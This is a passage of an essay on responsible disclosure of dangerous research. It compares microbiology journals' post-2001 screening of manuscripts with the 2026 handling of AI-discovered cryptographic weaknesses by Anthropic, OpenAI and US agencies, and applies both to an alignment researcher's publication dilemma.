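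### Microbiology journals

Microbiologists came closest to a proper count. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the American Society for Microbiology started checking papers submitted to its journals for information that could help terrorists. Reviewers and editors could refer papers that worried them to more senior editors.

By its own figures, the society received nearly 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. About 300 (2%) got special attention because they concerned organisms or toxins on the government's list of dangerous agents. Only two, or about one in 7,000, went to the full publications board.

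In 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists said in a joint statement that an editor might sometimes decide that publishing a paper would do more harm than good. They said that the authors should then change the paper or the journal should not publish it.

These figures are useful because the society screened every manuscript it received, including those whose authors had no worries. We therefore know the total number of manuscripts, which we don't for the forums. Screening was also quick, since an editor could compare a paper with a list of named organisms. AI has no such list of dangerous training methods, so somebody has to think about what each idea might lead to.

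The share of alignment drafts that deserve serious discussion is probably higher than one in 7,000. Most papers in microbiology journals have nothing to do with weapons, whereas a large share of alignment research studies the same systems that capabilities researchers are trying to improve. The society's checks also came after researchers had finished the work and might have presented it at conferences, and they could send a rejected paper somewhere else. Our researcher can ask before anyone has heard of her procedure, though her readers, unlike a journal, cannot reject it.

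### Secret findings in cryptography in 2026

The old dispute over cryptography returned in 2026, this time with AI companies in the academics' position. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation. On November 30, the company published further results about lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

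Anthropic and OpenAI had found other weaknesses that they didn't publish. The public learned of these on December 2, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but wanted companies and the government to upgrade their systems quickly.

According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong, the companies and the government had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. The government then issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. For months, a count of Anthropic's decisions based on its website would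 have included only results it had chosen to publish.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly, and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the consultation took.

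The government may want more than consultation. In early December The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic research, and limits on customers using commercial AI to find weaknesses. Rules like these would let the government decide who could do the research, while the 1981 scheme left the final decision to the author.

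The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but not slower research. She thought researchers should take care with discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to assess the danger and respond. But cryptography became trustworthy largely because people openly tried to break it, and a mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop an adversary from making the same discovery.

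Goldwasser has a commercial interest, which Fortune disclosed with her article. She co-founded a company that sells tools for computing on encrypted data, and most such tools depend on lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her argument in their own statement, also have an obvious interest in continuing their research.

Under her distinction, our researcher could keep testing the procedure while she waits for her readers. Some alignment researchers would object, because further tests could make the procedure more powerful. Secrecy also helps more in cryptography, because people can replace the weak systems in the meantime, as they can with software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own weak systems in the first half of 2027. They haven't said whether they will publish their methods after that.
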